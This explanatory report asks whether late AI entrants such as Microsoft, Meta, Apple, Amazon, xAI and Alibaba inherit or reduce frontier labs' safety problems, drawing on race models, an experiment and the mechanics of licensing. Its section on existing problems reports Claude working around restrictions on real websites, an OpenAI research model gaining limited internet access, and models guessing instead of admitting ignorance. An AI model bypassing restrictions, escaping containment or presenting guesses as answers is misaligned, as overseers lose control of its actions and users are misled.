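# Do technology giants that enter AI late inherit or reduce the safety problems of frontier labs?

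## The late entrants, how they obtained their models, and what counts as a safety problem

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text and other data, that can answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models of their time. In 2026 these are chiefly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Late entrants are well-funded companies that began to offer or train advanced general-purpose models after the frontier labs did. They include Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI and, in China, Alibaba.

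Late entrants could be safer than the leaders because they can study the leaders' failures and have the money to prevent them. They could also be less safe, because they may buy or copy a model that already has those failures, and they have lost time to make up. Which effect is larger probably depends a good deal on how the company got its model.

### Routes to a model

The quickest route is to license another company's model, paying to use it in one's own product. A licensee can use the model as it is or fine-tune it, which means training the finished model a bit further for a narrower purpose.

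A late entrant can copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs, with or without the owner's consent. In June 2026, Semafor described distillation as the way Chinese firms like DeepSeek made free versions of the American labs' models.

The expensive route is for a company to train its own model, which takes data, researchers and many chips. A rich latecomer can outspend almost anyone on capital spending, which is money put into long-lived assets such as chips and data centres.

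Apple and Amazon have relied on licensing. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, an analysis from mid-2025, placed Apple "nowhere near the cutting edge", with basic on-device models, a private cloud, and a deepening partnership with OpenAI. In January 2026, after Apple had postponed its promised overhaul of the Siri assistant, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would build on Gemini. This added a supplier but left Apple's approach largely unchanged. Stratechery rated Amazon's own models "poor" and thought its partnership with Anthropic fairly stable. Amazon is less dependent on having strong models of its own because it earns money whenever customers run AI on its cloud service, whoever made the model. Stratechery's assessments of both companies are more than a year old, and Amazon has continued training its own Nova models since.

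Meta has trained its own models from the start, and for years it gave away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download and modify. Critics panned Llama 4, released in April 2025, and Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions to raise the benchmark scores, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. It also tried to hire researchers from rival labs, reportedly with pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

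The first product of this work, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with closed weights. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the October announcement of two larger models, describes a fourteen-month "ground-up overhaul" and a training run at the company's gigawatt-scale Prometheus data centre. Meta is now close to the leaders. Riley's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (2026) reports that the stronger of the two models scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests that an outside firm runs itself, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Meta also competes on price. Its *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) claims that the model matches the best score of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost.

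xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 and which now belongs to SpaceX, also trains its own models, and it does so in a hurry. Musk said in June 2026 that new models "completely trained from scratch" would appear every month for the rest of the year, as IANS reported in *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). In August came a model that the company put level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as Hall reported in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026). The next one followed in September, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

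Alibaba's route is the hardest to classify. It trains the Qwen family of models itself and has released the weights of many of them. In November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights and claimed that it rivaled OpenAI and Anthropic (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*). But two months earlier, three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). If the agencies are right, Alibaba obtained its models partly by copying.

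| Company | Date of entry | Route | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2023 (Bing chatbot) | Licence from OpenAI, later its own training too | OpenAI models still in Copilot; own base model close to the one under GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Meta | February 2023 (Llama) | Own training | Two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on a broad index |
| Apple | October 2024 (Apple Intelligence) | Licence from OpenAI and Google; small models of its own | Relies on partners for advanced models |
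| Amazon | April 2023 (Titan models) | Licence from Anthropic, plus its own training | Sells Anthropic's models beside its own, which were weak in mid-2025 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | November 2023 (Grok) | Own training | Grok 4.7 out; claimed parity with leading models for Grok 4.6 |
| Alibaba | April 2023 (Qwen) | Own training; US agencies allege distillation | Qwen4-Max out; claims to rival the leaders |

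Google fits neither group well. It bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design that underlies nearly all of today's language models. But OpenAI released a popular chatbot first, in late 2022, and Google followed with Bard a few months later. Stratechery points out that a chatbot that answers questions directly threatens Search, whose advertising is an exceptionally good business. That threat may explain Google's delay. The same analysis rated Google's AI infrastructure the best of the five giants it looked at, and Google is now widely accepted as a leader. It makes most sense to treat its 2023 chatbots as a follower's products and its 2026 Gemini models as a leader's.

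### Microsoft's "very tight second" and its reversal

Microsoft is an unusual late entrant because it had a chatbot on the market before Google did, but OpenAI had trained the model. In April 2025 Microsoft had plenty of chips but was choosing not to use them for state-of-the-art models. It was a fast follower, a late entrant that stays a few months behind on purpose. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who had earlier co-founded DeepMind, called the strategy playing "a very tight second". Microsoft would build models three to six months behind the frontier, because waiting was cheaper and let the company concentrate on particular uses.

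In NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*, Suleyman explains staying behind in terms of money and focus. He does not cite safety as a reason, so the interview doesn't support describing the strategy as cautious. The strategy also depended on another company being first. Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI and ran OpenAI's models inside Copilot, its assistant. When OpenAI released a model that reasons before it answers, Copilot got a similar feature within weeks. Suleyman said that Microsoft must be able to do AI "self-sufficiently" in the long term, but he expected a deep partnership with OpenAI until at least 2030.

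About fourteen months later, on 2 June 2026, Suleyman's division at Microsoft presented seven models of its own. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that a rewritten agreement with OpenAI had left Microsoft free to compete directly. The keynote transcript, *Microsoft Build 2026* (Microsoft AI, 2026), puts the main model, MAI-Thinking-1, at 53% on a hard coding test, about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Suleyman told Semafor "we have the resources to make sure that we do catch up", in answer to critics who thought the leaders were too far ahead. He also refuses to let the company distil other firms' models.

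Suleyman said Microsoft had caught up with the state of the art of "just a few months ago". Taken literally, that means Microsoft was still a few months behind, but it was now training the models itself.

Since then the gap has narrowed further, though it is somewhat unclear by how much. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September 2026. Suleyman told staff that it beat the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol and needed a quarter of the computing power, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story.

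Suleyman claimed a little less in public in November. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's model scored a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text, so lower is better. OpenAI put GPT-4 at about 0.91 and its newest models below 0.8. Suleyman described Microsoft as "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the score places it somewhat behind OpenAI's best. The score is for a base model, before the further training that turns it into an assistant and teaches it what to decline, so it carries no information about safety.

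Microsoft has not stopped licensing models either. In July, *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the company was swapping in its own models to cut costs. But in August, Ali Farhadi, who leads its Superintelligence team, still described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission in an interview for *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026). 凤凰网 noted that in October Microsoft was still using OpenAI's models in Copilot and selling them to cloud customers. Blame for a fault in a 2026 Microsoft product is therefore hard to assign, because the fault might come from OpenAI's model, Microsoft's own, or the software around either.

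### Problems the frontier labs already have

Late entrants can only inherit safety problems that the frontier labs already have, and those labs have many. One is that models give false answers when they don't know the correct one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance. It found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026), while Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026). Because the rates differ so much, a claim that a late entrant is "as reliable as the frontier labs" means little unless it names the lab.

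The second problem is misuse, where leaders and followers are harder to tell apart. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Some attackers used cheap open models, while others bought illicitly resold access, which bypasses any checks a developer makes on its customers.

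Agents, which are models that use software tools to act on a user's behalf, create another kind of safety problem. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them on US government sites. In most cases, Claude had encountered a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal.

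OpenAI's example concerns containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test or training environment. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that one of its research models had gained limited internet access, and that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

A deployment failure is harmful, false or unauthorised behaviour by an AI product after release. False answers to customers qualify, and so does much misuse. The Anthropic and OpenAI episodes do not, since they happened in testing, training and internal use. The public knows the details of those episodes largely because the companies published them, so a late entrant with a clean public record may just have published less.

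### What "inherit" and "reduce" mean

A company can inherit a problem through the model itself. If it licenses a model that guesses when it should indicate uncertainty, its product will tend to guess too, unless the company adds a safeguard. Distillation can also pass on such tendencies, because the new model learns from the original model's outputs.

Late entrants can also inherit problems through shared staff, suppliers and methods, even without using another lab's model. Microsoft hired a co-founder of DeepMind to run its AI work. Meta bought nearly half of a data supplier that had served its competitors, and recruited researchers from those competitors. Developers who learned at the same few labs and train models on similar data with similar techniques will probably run into similar faults.

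The remaining channel is commercial incentive. A late entrant wants users, revenue and a high leaderboard ranking, as the leaders do, perhaps more urgently. Semafor noted that Microsoft's shares were down 16% for the year when Suleyman was promising to catch up. Llama 4's benchmark scores are an example of the problems this pressure can cause, and Meta did not need another company's model for them to occur.

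The remedy for a safety problem depends on how the company acquired it. A company that ended its licence and trained its own model would avoid the faults that come with the licensed model. This would do little about faults in the methods that developers share, and it could increase commercial pressure, since the company would have a very large training bill to justify.

A late entrant reduces a safety problem if it has fewer or milder failures than frontier labs for comparable use. Raw counts of failures are misleading because they also depend on how many people use a product and what it can do. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and a product with a hundredth of that audience should generate far fewer complaints even if it is equally faulty. Similarly, a feature that only summarises messages has fewer ways to go wrong than an agent with access to a bank account.

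Everyday reliability and severe risk need separate answers. Everyday reliability is about ordinary errors that show up in use, such as an invented court case or a deleted file. Severe risks are rare events that would cause very large harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The evidence on these comes mostly from tests, because waiting for them to happen would be too dangerous.

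Testers check whether a model refuses requests it has been trained not to serve. They also measure the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that get a model to do what it should not (lower is safer). They have to allow for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because it can make the model's behaviour in tests unrepresentative. A company is supposed to use such findings to make release decisions under its safety framework, its published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results.

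Meta's October launch shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. In one legal benchmark, a model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion and passes checks for invented content. Muse Wonder Full passed only 13.1% of the tasks, but the best rival in Meta's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 8.6%. On severe risk, Riley reports, Meta could not rule out that the model would reach the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats if its protections were removed. Meta rated the model with protections "moderate or lower" under its own framework and released it before publishing the full safety report.

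## What race models and a behavioural experiment say about companies that are behind

A single launch can't show whether being behind makes a company rush. Meta's release of a model in October before its full safety report looks like an attempt to catch up quickly, but leading companies hurry too. Economists and AI researchers have studied this question with race models, small mathematical games in which each player trades speed against caution. These models contain almost no data from real companies. They show what a self-interested developer would do under given assumptions, so their usefulness depends on how realistic those assumptions are.

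### How a close second affects the leader

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), whose model much of the later work cites, describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

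A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the most the second team can get by winning is therefore about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and that success is worth 1 − e to the loser. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

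s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have while still winning, which is Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. This matches the paper's result, min(1, Δ/e).

With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives the leader a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster. The second team could overtake by cutting its own safety level to 0.4, for a payoff of 0.4. It gets the same payoff by letting the leader win (0.8 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the second team improves enough to narrow the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

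In the model, a follower who closes the gap makes the leader less safe. The leader still wins, and any disaster comes from the leader's AI. This doesn't show that the follower's own products are less safe, because the follower never finishes one. The model's closest support for that claim is that a team needs to give up more safety to win from behind than the leader does to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues also analyse a version in which each team knows only its own capability, and in that version weaker teams do choose less safety. With two teams and e = 0.5, a team's safety is its capability divided by 1.5, up to a maximum of 1. A team with capability 1.2 chooses 0.8, and a team with capability 0.3 chooses 0.2. This is closer to the popular picture of a careless straggler, though the stronger team still wins. But the result is about weak teams, and a company that enters late isn't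 necessarily weak. Meta entered after OpenAI and has nearly caught up.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, everyone knows them, and e is 0.5, the paper's formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. But in the version where each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the risk if capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

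Nobody has measured c, s or e for a real company, so the percentages only illustrate the mechanism. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model for firms, notes that a disaster leaves every firm with a payoff of zero, so it hurts them all equally. That is a reasonable description of losing control of a very powerful AI, but a poor one of a chatbot that invents a refund policy, which mostly harms the company that released it and its customers. The model therefore applies to severe risk and is of little use for judging everyday reliability.

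### When cutting corners pays

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes the opposite, that the risk falls on the player who takes it. Developers in its race choose SAFE or UNSAFE over many rounds. Unsafe work is faster and saves the cost of precautions, but it can lead to a setback that wipes out the player's earnings. Others may also discover the unsafe work in any round, and the player then earns nothing from that round. Players copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate an optimal strategy, and the researchers work out which behaviour spreads.

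Suppose the final prize is close and much larger than the income along the way, and unsafe work is v times as fast as safe work. Two unsafe players then earn the prize at v times the rate of two safe players, but each keeps the prize only if it avoids the setback. Safe play is better for both when the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/v. For safe play to spread by imitation, the probability has to be above 1 − 1/(3v). This threshold is higher because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

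At v = 1.5 the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, the players would all be better off developing safely, yet unsafe behaviour takes over. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. Below 33%, they consider unsafe development the better outcome, but their measure of welfare averages the developers' payoffs and leaves out harm to the public.

The dilemma zone grows with the number of teams, because a single UNSAFE player can win the race against a group of safe ones. Another entrant therefore makes it more likely that some team cuts corners on safety. That team could equally be an incumbent, because the players in this model differ only in strategy.

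When the prize is far away, however, safe play spreads by itself for most levels of risk. This matters for late entrants because they probably disagree about how long the race is. A company that expects to sell phones or office software for decades has less reason to rush than one that thinks the next year or two will settle the market, even if both are equally far behind in AI.

### More competitors, and richer ones

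The two older models do not include budgets, which is a serious gap when the question is whether very rich companies behave differently. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first but leaves less for safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms sends a larger share to speed and makes AGI more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

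There is also a critical number of firms above which they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so the firm may as well race and hope to win.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster depends on how many firms are racing. With few firms, extra money can make AGI safer, because firms put some of it into safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra money makes AGI more dangerous. So a latecomer's wealth could raise or lower the risk.

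The implications for Meta or Microsoft are less clear. The result about more firms assumes that the industry's total resources stay fixed, but a rich entrant brings its own money, so it increases both the number of firms and the total resources. In an uncrowded race, these two changes could push risk in opposite directions.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the effect of another competitor. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for research into stronger models. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize and adds to a risk of catastrophe that all labs share. Gan calculates a "hurdle", which is how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept the delay. With N labs the hurdle is

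Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed creates. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from.

| Competing labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
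|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to reproduce it with three labs. The table is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, and even the direction depends partly on an assumption. The main version assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same for any number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, labs can respond to a newcomer by doing less research, but total risk still rises with each added lab in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs.

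All the labs in this model are identical in equilibrium, so none of them is late. But the formula for the prize suggests why a latecomer would keep trying. If one lab is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other, it has a 55% chance of winning and each rival has about a 22% chance, which a rich company might well think is worth paying for.

Gan's model can't show whether an entrant would neglect safety, because it fixes each lab's safety work at 5% of computing power. When every lab is required to spend 25%, the labs race harder, using all of the remaining 75% for capability research, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 53.6%. Gan likewise expects little slowing from the accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026, because it commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed.

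The models differ on whether one careful entrant would slow the others down. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm convincingly commits to going slower and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with what a losing lab keeps. With a smaller prize, they speed up. In the main calibration, a slight slowdown by one lab does not change its rivals' pace.

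Late entrants have also been the ones to give their models away, as Meta did for years and Alibaba often does. Gan finds that openness could end the race if all labs published every capability finding at once, because none could then get ahead. One company releasing finished weights while its rivals keep their research private does not meet that condition.

### What the follower does when it catches up

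*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the model that deals most directly with a follower. Two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, and they can pause and restart. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Disaster can occur only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, and the risk grows with the gap. A firm that is behind therefore adds no risk by speeding up, at least until it catches up with the leader.

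The outcome can still be safe when a follower rushes to catch up, as long as it slows down once it has. In the cautious equilibrium, called pacing, the follower goes at full speed, while the leader, if it isn't too far beyond what is safe, holds back and lets the follower catch up. The two then advance together, no faster than safety knowledge does.

The leader's behaviour depends on whether it expects its rival to slow down after catching up. In one example, the leader starts exactly at the safe limit with a small lead. If its rival will never slow down, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by holding back and 0.3448 by racing, so it races. If the rival will slow down after catching up, holding back becomes worthwhile.

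The size of the risk determines which equilibria exist. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and g the speed of safety progress, on a scale where 1 is the firms' top speed. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these thresholds, both are equilibria. In the example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The risk of 0.9 falls between them, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

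Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a firm's progress only when it releases a product, the firm can race in private and build a lead before anyone responds. The longer rivals take to find out, the more tempting this is. An earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can't restart. If each firm learns too late that the other has stopped, or thinks the other is too likely never to stop, both may race until disaster is certain.

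Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that danger is lowest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capability. The conclusions differ because teams in their model choose once and can't react to each other, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut safety. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms watch each other and respond, which makes restraint possible. This seems closer to the AI industry, where companies release new models every few months and outside firms rank them within days.

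Fudenberg and Koh study two firms, so their analysis mostly doesn't cover a third entrant. The exception is *Racing to Ruin*, which notes that the limit on how far firms race can extend to any number of firms if each sees immediately when another stops. In practice, the other firms would have to see and believe that each additional entrant had stopped. On this account, a late entrant does more damage by being unpredictable or secretive than by being fast.

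### Companies with more to lose

Most of these models treat rivals as identical except for their progress. An old objection is that rivals also differ in how much a failure would harm them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, describes the ordinary reasons companies make safe products. An unsafe product damages a company's reputation and can lead to lawsuits or burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years should take these consequences seriously.

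By this argument, launching now is better for a company than waiting if G is greater than p × L, where G is what the company gains by not waiting, p is the probability of a serious failure, and L is the company's loss if the failure happens.

Suppose, using invented figures, that G = 2 and p = 10%. A start-up with L = 5 has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than G, so it launches. An established company with the same product and the same odds but L = 50 has an expected loss of 5, which is more than G, so it waits. The dividing line is L = 20, where the expected loss equals G.

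This calculation suggests that latecomers are not always reckless. Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are late in AI but already had large businesses, so by this reasoning they should be more careful than OpenAI was when it released ChatGPT. xAI, which began with no customers to lose, is closer to the start-up in the example.

However, G can also be larger for an established company. If a rival's chatbot threatens its main business, as ChatGPT threatened Google's search advertising, the company can lose a lot of money by waiting. With G = 6, the company with L = 50 launches too. So a company's size alone isn't enough to predict what it will do. In practice, some late entrants have rushed products out and others have held them back until they worked.

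A follower can also lower p by learning from the leader's mistakes. Askell and colleagues list several known advantages of entering a market second, including free use of the first company's research and better information about customers and rules. In the example, the established company should wait until p is below 4%. If watching the leader's failures brings p down to 3%, the expected loss is 1.5 and launching is worthwhile. The follower would then be late because it was careful, and its product would be safer than the leader's first one. Microsoft's "very tight second" strategy would have left time to learn such lessons, although that wasn't the stated reason.

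A follower can learn this way only if the leader's failures are public and the follower can fix their cause, which is difficult if it licenses the same model. Older industries offer better evidence than AI does on how much companies learn from each other's failures.

Another weakness of the objection is that L includes only the company's own losses. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they may not punish an unsafe one. Harm to people who never bought the product may cost the company nothing unless the law makes it pay. And however severe the harm to others, a company can't lose more than everything it has. Having more to lose is therefore a better reason to expect a company to make reliable everyday products than to expect it to take care over catastrophes.

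Liability law could narrow this gap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. It also finds that well-designed private liability would deter unsafe deployment even when the worst outcome is extinction. The reasoning is that smaller accidents and extinction would come from the same underlying fault, so a company that fears paying for the smaller accidents has a reason to prevent both.

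Askell and colleagues accept that competition can erode these ordinary incentives. They also note that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead is large, as in the Δ/e formula. They add that the pressure depends on a real advantage in coming first. If second place is nearly as profitable, a company that is behind has little reason to take risks to catch up.

### An experiment with pairs of players

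Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the race from the 2019 model, which Han also worked on. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. A player who chose it against a rival who chose Safe got 2.4 points, and the rival got 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

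The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90% for a winner who had always chosen it. Losers faced no such risk, so a player who stayed behind had no penalty for unsafe choices. This matters for interpreting the results, because a real follower whose product harms its customers suffers consequences whether it is ahead or behind.

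The researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. They expected less Unsafe play with a 90% maximum risk than with 60%, but the rate was about 56% in both groups. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how they played, but it didn't. After seeing how people played in the first two groups, they added the 10% group. Its rate of Unsafe play was 64%, a modest but statistically significant difference.

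Some unsafe play made sense in every group, which helps explain why risk had only a small effect. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize instead of half. In a nine-round game, that choice adds at most a 10% chance of a setback, even in the highest-risk group.

The results about competition come from exploratory analysis that the researchers did after their planned tests failed. The clearest result is that players followed their rivals. In the fullest statistical models, a rival's Unsafe choice made a player more likely to play Unsafe in the next round, with a coefficient of about 0.6. For a player who had just played Safe and was otherwise equally likely to choose either option, this raises the chance of playing Unsafe from 50% to about 65%.

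The evidence on being behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. That effect was barely significant when the model included players' first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant without them (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. In the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, the effects of position and of the rival's choice both narrowly missed significance.

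Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, partly because unsafe choices are how a player gets ahead in the game. This makes it hard to separate a player's position from their past risk-taking. A player may be behind because they were careful and a less careful rival overtook them. The paper warns against reading the round-by-round results as cause and effect.

Earlier experiments make it seem plausible that some people gamble when they are losing, though the size of the effect depends a lot on the setting. Fernández Domingos and Han cite studies of tournaments in which people took more risks when their chance of winning was low, when risk-taking improved their relative performance, or when the winner took most of the reward. Other studies they cite found that the effect varies with the rules, a person's standing and their earlier wins or losses.

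The experiment is only limited evidence about how companies behave. The players were strangers with a few pounds at stake in a session of about 20 minutes. They had no lawyers, safety staff or regulators, and no customers who would remember what they did. Both players in a pair started level, so nobody entered late or had more money than their opponent. The only danger was to the player's own winnings, so the experiment left out harm to everyone else.

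A game like this can test whether a mechanism works on people at all. This one suggests that unsafe choices can spread between competitors who have no special liking for risk. Decisions to launch an AI product often come down to a few executives watching a few rivals, so the same thing could happen in companies, though the experiment can't show how often. A latecomer could loosen its precautions after a leader does, or a leader after a latecomer. To find out whether either happens, researchers would need to know when companies shortened their safety testing and what their rivals had released just before.

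## What carries over when a company licenses or copies a model

A company that licenses or copies a model starts with some of the original developer's safeguards and some of its faults. Whether a safeguard carries over depends on where it is implemented. Some safeguards are part of the model itself, some are separate programs that the developer runs around it, and others exist only in the product that people use.

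### Which safeguards come with a licence

A company that licenses or copies a model also gets its trained refusals. Late in training, developers teach a model to decline certain requests, and this behavior is stored in the same weights as the rest of what it learned. Any product that runs the model unchanged will therefore tend to refuse the same requests and share the model's unwanted behaviors.

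Filters are less certain to carry over. A filter is a separate program that checks what the user types or what the model answers, and blocks some of it. A developer can run filters on every request through its own servers, but it loses that control when another company hosts the model. For instance, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud with its own default filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A company that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines gets no filters unless it installs some.

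Many other safeguards need information that only the product's owner has. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT's users so it could treat teenagers differently. Another company's app that runs on the same OpenAI model doesn't benefit, because the age estimation is part of ChatGPT rather than the model.

| Safeguard | Who usually provides it | What a licensee gets |
|---|---|---|
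| Trained refusals | Model's developer | Included, though fine-tuning can weaken them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer or cloud host | Depends on who hosts the model and on the contract |
| Standing instructions to the model | Licensee | Must write its own |
| Search and citation of sources | Licensee, or a supplier it chooses | Must build or buy |
| Limits on what tools the model can use | Licensee | Must set its own |
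| Monitoring for misuse | Developer, host and licensee | Developer may spot abuse on its own servers, but knows little about the licensee's users |
| Age checks | Licensee | Must build its own |

The licensee's share of the safety work grows as a product does more. A chatbot that only answers questions relies heavily on the model's training for its safety. An assistant that can read email and send messages also needs rules about which messages it may send and whether it should ask first. The model's developer can make it more cautious in general, but doesn't know what the assistant has access to.

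A product can therefore be much safer or much less safe than another built on the same model. Comparing such products is the most direct way to see how much of a fault comes from the model, though no real pair allows a perfectly controlled comparison.

### Copilot and ChatGPT on the news

In mid-2025 Microsoft's Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, so it is natural to compare it with ChatGPT. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a large test of both, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The test also covered Perplexity, an AI search service, and Google's Gemini.

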